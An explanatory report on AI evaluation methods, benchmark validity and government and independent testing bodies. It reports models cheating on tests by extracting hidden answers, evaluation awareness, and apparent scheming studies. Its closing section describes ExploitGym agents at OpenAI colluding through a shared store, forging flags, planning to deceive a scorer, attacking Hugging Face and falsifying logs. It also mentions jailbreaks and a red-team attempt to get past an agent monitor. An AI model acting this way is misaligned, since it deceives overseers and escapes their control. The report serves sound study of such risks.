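Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passes four of those five, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on tasks of that length runs from 28% to 99%, so it could fail most such tasks or pass nearly all of them. Repeating the same five tasks would add little information about how the model would do on others of that length.

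Adding long tasks to a test takes a lot of skilled labor. If METR times three professionals on a 40-hour task, they spend three working weeks producing one data point. Long tasks that a computer can mark may also be unusually easy for AI, because a precise specification lets a model test its own work and keep improving it. Burnham makes this point about programming jobs that would take a person weeks.

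METR has nonetheless added long tasks, raising the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 in its January update. Even after the November additions, Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### Cheating

A model cheats, in METR's sense, when it gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

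| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

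The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so the choice of scoring rule could easily change the estimate by more than the difference between two generations of models. METR treated none of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

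Evaluators can close loopholes as they find them. They can also state the rules more clearly, since METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. In FrontierMath Erdős, a separate program checks each proof outside the environment where the model works, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of the tools. Few business tasks have answers that a program can check so completely.

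### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would at work. Good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

This can make a clean result hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's faults because they were fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have become better behaved or better at escaping notice. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't determine which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

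Studying real use is one way to avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work to look for behaviour such as false or overconfident claims of success. The agents were doing jobs for users, so awareness of a test should matter much less. But transcripts of ordinary work can't reveal dangerous abilities that no user asked the agents to use, so evaluators still need tests to look for them.

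### Outcomes and steps

Most tests of agents record only whether the agent succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also read the logs of what the agent did. Their main example is τ-bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows the airline's written policy. They counted a task as reliable only if the agent would succeed at it five times in a row, so an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score only 0.8⁵, or 33%.

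Thirteen models averaged 20.8%. Kirgis and colleagues looked first at the tasks that nearly every agent failed, had AI judges read the logs, and then checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

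The agents averaged 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. They passed about 10 of all 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 sound ones, so they almost never passed a faulty task.

The logs also showed weaknesses that were not visible in the score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly equal. An airline that chose between them by score could have ended up with the one that grants far more improper refunds.

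Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict future behaviour, and that an agent that succeeds by luck or by a dangerous route may fail if conditions change slightly. This is their reply to the fair objection that only results matter in business. The reply is convincing for an agent that can make payments, but less so for one that drafts letters, because a person sees the whole letter before it goes out.

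A more practical objection is that logs can be extremely long, so evaluators use AI judges to read them, and these make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. Some of the team work for organisations that build log-reading tools, but the τ-bench results support their argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, increasingly analyses logs from its own tests, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

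### From a valid score to a firm's own work

Even an accurate score measures performance only on the test's tasks, which usually differ from a firm's work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, while jobs are messier and more open-ended. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task. Naam points out that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks even within computer science. For the same reason, METR warned that its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

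An answer may also be correct but not good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. A firm may also care most about a quality that an overall score hides. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on office projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of comparisons between them. But Sol still led all models on presentation quality, so a consultancy that sells slide decks might reasonably keep the older model.

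Risk depends on what happens when the model fails, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Suppose two agents each handle 98% of a firm's 10,000 monthly refund requests correctly, so each makes 200 mistakes a month. When the first agent fails, it passes an easy request to an employee, who spends five minutes on it. These mistakes take up about 17 hours of staff time. When the second agent fails, it refunds twice the correct amount. If the correct refund averages €60, these mistakes cost the firm €12,000. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents in tests have made errors like the second agent's, with refunds or charges more than double the correct amount.

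A test may miss rare but serious mistakes. If the firm tests 500 requests and sees no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, since the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be 60 serious errors. The firm can reduce the damage without a better model, for example by capping the refunds the agent can issue on its own. Because such safeguards affect the damage, two firms using the same model with the same score can face very different risks.

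### What flawed tests still show

A flawed test can still rank models and show a trend. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the order of the models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied. Models tend to all lose the same point on a faulty problem. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, even in different fields, so a ranking is less likely to come from the quirks of one test.

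Epoch offers two explanations for this agreement between tests. Models may have some general ability, like intelligence in people, or developers may work hard on every field that benchmarks cover. If the first explanation is right, a high-ranking model should also be good at the work of a firm in an unusual line of business, but if the second is right, developers may not have trained the model for that work.

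A ranking is trustworthy if all the models took the same version of the test in the same harness, the test's faults affected them about equally, and the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness is much larger than chance would produce, but a lead of one problem on FrontierMath could be due to chance. Leaks and cheating are more damaging than ordinary errors because they can help one model more than another.

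A constant error does little to distort a trend. If a test always marks a fifth of correct answers wrong, scores will still rise as models improve, only less steeply. Errors that change over time are more misleading. Answers spread online and into training data, and newer models may be better at finding loopholes, so the same test can become easier year by year. The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro therefore probably overstates the improvement in programming, though nobody has measured by how much.

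Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but not of a fault that most of them share. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* reports that, on simulated data, its method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also acknowledges that the method inherits most of the limitations of the benchmarks it uses. If developers began to train heavily for the popular benchmarks, the index could show a speed-up that customers would never notice in their work.

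A firm can sensibly use a ranking to choose two or three models to try, and the trend to estimate how soon to try again. To decide whether any of them is good enough to issue refunds, it needs the model's absolute error rate on the firm's own requests, which neither a ranking nor a trend provides.

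## Government institutes that test AI models

A few governments test frontier models themselves, sometimes before release. The best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre that has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. Both started in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. They mainly test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Few firms would test for these abilities when choosing software to handle refunds.

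The two bodies have since developed very differently. AISI has about eight times the budget of CAISSI and has published an analysis of two years of tests. CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports.

### How a test before release works

Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. When a government institute does this by agreement with the developer, there are six main steps:

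1. The institute and the developer agree on access. They have to settle which models the institute may test, what it must keep secret and what it may publish. As of February 2026, AISI had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
2. The developer gives the institute access to the unreleased model. To measure what the model can do, testers ideally need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to describe an attack may still know how to carry it out. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will get.
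3. The institute fits its work into the time before launch. The developer chooses the launch date and can therefore leave the testers very little time.
4. The testers run their evaluations. Some are sets of questions and others are long tasks in a simulated environment. Specialists also try to "jailbreak" the model, which means finding inputs that make it do what its safeguards should prevent.
5. The institute tells the developer what it found, so that the developer can fix problems before launch. AISI reportedly found several serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the weaknesses were gone by the time the model came out.
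6. The developer decides whether to release the model. The public may get a summary from the institute or in the system card, which is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The rest goes only to the people whom the agreement allows to see it.

AISI is a research organisation, so its findings do not bind the developer at the sixth step. The developer may also keep changing the model after the test.

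### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April and May 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In this kind of attack, the intruder starts with little access, looks for other machines, steals passwords and uses them to get further in. Later steps depend on what the model obtained in earlier ones, such as passwords.

This makes the result sensitive to small differences in ability. Suppose that a model has the same chance, *p*, of getting through each step and that a run ends at the first failure. Its chance of finishing the attack is *p*³², and the average number of steps it completes is *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*). The following figures illustrate this and are not AISI's results:

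| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance of finishing at least once in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |

Counting the steps a model completes gives testers an earlier warning than recording only whether it finishes, because the number of completed steps rises more evenly. The share of models' attempts that finish might stay near zero for several generations and then jump suddenly.

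The last column shows why one run is not enough. The weakest model in the table would probably fail all ten runs, and a tester might conclude that it can't carry out the attack. But someone who made 100 attempts could expect about three successes. Real models are more complicated, since some steps are harder than others and a model may find a way around an obstacle. If every run stops at the same step, testers can see this in the logs and watch for the first model that gets past that step.

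Testers also usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use in a test. AISI found that evaluators need to set high limits to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks. A model that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one, and a criminal or a hostile state may be willing to pay for the extra tokens. A published result is therefore hard to interpret without the token limit and the number of runs.

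A simulated network can also be easier to attack than a real one, for instance if nobody monitors it and no alarm goes off. Success in such a simulation shows that the model can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, which is still useful to know because many firms have one.

Tests like this are relevant even to firms that will never buy the model, since their attackers may use it, and a firm that reviews only the AI it uses would miss that risk. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

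### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in April 2023 with an initial budget of £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". He turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind, that November at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

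In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's research has remained fairly broad, although some observers took the new name as a sign that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It found that training chatbots to be politically persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive but less accurate, and that nearly one in ten people in the UK used AI for emotional purposes every week.

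AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A page on the institute's website dated 30 November still listed it under the old department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, oversees its work.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would make that budget about $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent the money evenly over three years, it would have an extra £40 million a year. Burnham's office has also mentioned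 £500 million, but that includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

The extra money came after several companies' models had been involved in security incidents. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites two days before the announcement because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

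In December 2025, AISI published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on evaluations since November 2023 in fields that matter for national security and public safety. AISI found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Such help could speed up the development of vaccines or weapons.

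AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with stronger safeguards (ten hours rather than 15 minutes). But safeguards varied from model to model, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. A firm that offers customers a chatbot should therefore assume that a skilled and patient person can get around its safeguards, and should limit what the chatbot can access.

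Firms can also use some of AISI's tools. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running standard tests on AI models, and in June 2026 it began releasing other parts of its evaluation software. A bank with its own programmers could use Inspect to repeat a set of tests whenever a supplier changes a model. The bank would still have to write test cases based on its own work, and a small business would probably need a consultant to do any of this.

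### The directors' letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and the government published their four-page letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said they believed that, without a change of course, AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, but that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

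Their main reason was the growing use of AI to develop AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia gives some of the evidence in the letter:

- Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February.
- AI had a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, though the company had not yet seen a new model developed without people.
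- The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, at the prices customers pay for the models and leaving out pay in shares.

The third figure implies a roughly 12-fold increase within a year. It measures the amount of work agents do, not its quality. OpenAI estimated that in October agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, so much of those six days may be wasted effort.

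De Zoete and Burnikell argued that AI research can be dangerous without being fully automated. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. Errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors thought that automation could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They accepted that progress might be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

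Most of the figures come from the developers' own estimates, which AISI could not produce itself. This is partly a strength, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute information about work inside their companies that no test of a finished model would reveal. But the government's warning about the companies therefore depends on what they chose to measure and share.

Burnham responded on the day of publication. He told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and called for international agreement on four principles. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out:

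1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. In the meantime, AISI will publish proposals for voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, making automated research transparent and managing risks.

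Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported Burnham's call for a pact, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts that call with the position of President Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so a British standard will have little effect on them unless they choose to follow it or the US government supports it.

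### Whether consent is enough

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that many AI companies had not given the institute access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that many companies were waiting for the UK and US institutes to agree on common procedures. The request was reasonable, since a company would not want to go through a different process in every country, but it also postponed the tests.

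Access became doubtful again in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Both companies still gave the institute data for the directors' letter two months later. But an agreement that lets developers decide which models to submit can leave gaps in the record at the most important points, because the developer of an unusually dangerous model has the most reason to withhold it, or at least delay the test.

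In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes AISI's position as a "delicate path" because it keeps Britain in touch with the development of powerful AI while calls for regulation increase. The argument for voluntary testing is that a developer can help testers far more than a law can force it to. The developer can explain how a model works, lend engineers, provide a version without safeguards and fix a problem within days. A company that sees the institute as a prosecutor might hand over only what the law requires. British governments have also been reluctant to legislate early, in part because progress in AI could soon make a law obsolete.

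Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, disagrees. He told IT Pro that developers were unlikely to let the world look "under the hood" voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This might work for products sold in Britain, but it would be harder to apply to a model that a company in San Francisco uses only internally. Developers could also respond by launching their products later in Britain than elsewhere.

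Even some AI companies no longer defend a voluntary system. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for US laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators and let the government halt a model's development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied. A careful company would benefit from such a law, because under a voluntary system it can fall behind rivals that don't delay. Anthropic had just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

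David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many firms with small custom models can't. This is a good argument for exempting small models from expensive tests, although safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's argument is a weak one against testing the few frontier models, because their developers spend far more on training than any test would cost.

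Legal powers would solve only part of the problem. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some models may never go on sale. A test just before release, whether voluntary or compulsory, comes too late for these models. If a developer used a model internally for four months and capability doubled in that time, the institute would be testing a model half as capable as the developer's latest. A law would have to give officials access when a developer starts to use a model, and they would need enough skilled staff to use that access. The EU's AI Office already has the power to request documents, run evaluations and propose fines.

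AISI therefore works best as a source of expertise for governments and developers that want it. It is less reliable as a monitor, because it can't count on testing every important model.

### The US centre and its three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of NIST, the US standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to the president, became its head a few months later. More than 200 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, joined a consortium to work with it, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models.

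In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation "for far too long". The centre would still evaluate AI systems and keep them secure, but it would also promote American innovation and oppose burdensome foreign rules. It became CAISSI in October 2026, after Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence".

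CAISI's budget has hardly changed. Congress provided $10 million in March 2024 and up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from minutes to about twelve hours, and longer tests cost more. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on one run of ARC-AGI-3. At that price, CAISI's budget would cover fewer than 400 runs, with nothing left for staff.

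According to the Associated Press, the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since then.

In the summer of 2026, or possibly a little earlier, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress were asking for an explanation by August. OpenAI had by then called for more money and support for the centre. A company might want a stronger examiner because a trusted government test could reassure its customers and spare it from having to satisfy 50 state governments separately.

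Without these reports, the public can't tell how much testing CAISSI does. It may have continued to test models and brief officials in secret, but those tests can't help businesses that never hear about them. The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The US road safety agency sets national standards and publishes crash-test data, so buyers can compare cars before choosing one. AI has no equivalent, partly because a car behaves much the same for every driver, while an AI model's behaviour depends heavily on the software around it and the job it does.

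### The unpublished testing framework

The US government has not published its framework for testing frontier models before deployment, in which CAISI plays a part. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, writes that the framework determines which frontier models developers can release and that almost nobody knows what is in it. Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them. The government promptly sent 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

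Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them and plan its launch date. A newcomer may learn only after finishing a model that it needs another three months of work. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the government to publish the framework.

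There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the testing secret. If the government published its exact questions about nerve agents, developers could train their models to pass, and the questions might help someone make a weapon. But officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines, the fields they test and the grounds for holding back a model without revealing the questions, as exam boards do with their exams every year.

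The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) similarly calls for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in law, so that US companies and their customers can understand the rules. The senators argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving companies' incentive to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly against real dangers. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

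A business that plans to build a service on a new model needs to know whether the government might delay or restrict that model. At present the business would have to ask the developer, which may not be free to answer.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, argues more generally that people should not have to accept the results of AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". People need a good deal of that faith to trust a secret test by a body that no longer publishes its findings.

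### A bill to make the centre permanent

No law establishes the centre, so an administration can rename it, change its task or perhaps close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

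Even the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, more than AISI's budget at the time, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on the number of technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher sum but did not want an argument about money to hold up the bill.

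A law would protect the centre from abolition by decree and make it easier to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies whose models it tests. It would guarantee the centre's independence only if Congress added provisions for that, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results.

### Closeness to power

In October 2026 the broadcaster CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had been asked to report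 informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that politics will influence the results. The president has made winning the AI race with China a priority, so officials who report to his staff might soften or withhold a finding that the leading American model is dangerous. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, adds that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Those are the risks most likely to concern an ordinary business, which is more likely to face a complaint about a biased hiring tool than a question about biological weapons.

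Others think the centre could gain attention, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. This argument has some merit, because people with authority may never read even an excellent report from a small office deep inside the Commerce Department. Whittlestone and Clark based their case for monitoring AI from inside government partly on the same argument.

In Britain, AISI moved into the prime minister's department in July 2026, and four months later a letter from its directors led to a Cabinet committee and a plan for an international agreement. Being close to the prime minister seems to have given the institute influence. But the letter also suited Burnham, who asked AISI to publish it and was about to make AI the main subject of his year leading the G20. A letter that embarrassed him would better test the institute's independence.

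Whether a testing institute may publish its results probably matters more than which office it reports to. If AISI changed a conclusion under pressure, outside researchers could compare it with earlier results and question the change. CAISI's critics have no recent results to compare. The White House could answer much of the criticism by letting the centre publish again, whichever office it reports to.

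CAISI's role is also unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing is for if the administration also encourages the largest companies to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that only a government can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks to write the tests. Another is that a government doesn't need the developer as a paying customer, as a hired evaluator does. Both answers hold only if the centre has enough money and staff to do the work.

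### Other countries and the international network

Several other governments have founded institutes, most of them with far less money than AISI:

| Country | Start | Home | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency | about 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
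| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (planned) |
| Canada | November 2024 | the federal industry department | C$50 million over five years |
| India | announced January 2025 | several universities and research institutes | possibly ₹200 million to start |
| Australia | announced November 2025 | the federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years |

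An institute of 23 people can't run a full set of tests on every frontier model, but it can concentrate on questions that British and American institutes are likely to neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Japanese as in English. India's government chose to focus on setting standards and detecting harm rather than on regulation, and spread the work among existing institutions. In China, universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

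In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes. The countries were the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy. Kenya joined later and is the only African member. Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that omits the word "safety", which the UK and US institutes had already dropped from theirs. AISI coordinates the network.

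The members have carried out joint tests, including one in July 2025 on how to evaluate AI agents, with particular attention to leaks of sensitive information and to cybersecurity. Its main purpose was to study the testing methods. If two institutes test the same agent and get different results, the cause must be chance or how they tested it, and they can look for differences in their prompts, tools or scoring. Without this work, a Korean score and a British score could differ by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the agents.

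Common methods would also address Clegg's 2024 complaint, because a developer could go through one set of tests and every member could use the results. So far the institutes have cooperated mostly on research and through bilateral agreements. In May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work on evaluation methods. In June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

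Shared test results would be especially useful to countries without a frontier developer. Their businesses use the same American models, but their governments have little power to demand access from foreign companies. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise could help them if the developers let AISI pass on what it learns.

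## Independent evaluators and public trackers

Much of what the public knows about frontier models comes from organizations outside government, and what each can find out depends largely on its access. METR and Apollo Research test models with the developers' cooperation, sometimes before release, and some of their staff now work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Trackers such as Epoch AI mostly use models anyone can buy. International panels review the evidence for governments and do no testing of their own.

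### Evaluators that work with developers

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. It estimates time horizons, tests models before release, and reviews what developers write about their own risks. It typically publishes two or three times a month. Its latest publication, in November 2026, is a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In the six months to August 2026, donors committed about $71 million to METR, seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though they may spread the money over several years.

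On its website, METR labels each evaluation by whether the developer took part. It describes every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model as a partnership. The three evaluations done without company involvement covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Its *Scheming research* lists later evaluations, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That evaluation covered deception and sabotage and compared the model with earlier pre-release versions.

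OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests covering long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Evaluators' access varies, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to describe its types and levels. This would help readers tell whether an outside evaluator had spent two days typing prompts or two months with the training data.

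METR has also begun to study how developers use AI internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside their own companies. In a separate exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results in October.

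### What METR learned at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

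The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had impossible tasks, because nobody could have used the flaw for an attack. The investigators reconstructed what happened next:

1. Agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others' activity.
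2. One agent began to leave messages in the store by creating folders. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 did so in the end. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. The agents soon worked out how to forge a flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of what they had done and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way.
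4. They started joint projects to deceive the scorer. One agent coordinated much of this and sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of these projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer never ran the check the agents anticipated, so a forged flag would have been enough.

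The investigators could say something about motive because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, whereas a benchmark score would show only which agents passed. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale, by running a different command from the one in the log. A firm that uses agents should therefore keep its logs where the agents can't change them.

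OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term they kept seeing in the messages, was a stage of some project. It was part of an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. If they had stopped after two days, their account of who organised the work might have been wrong.

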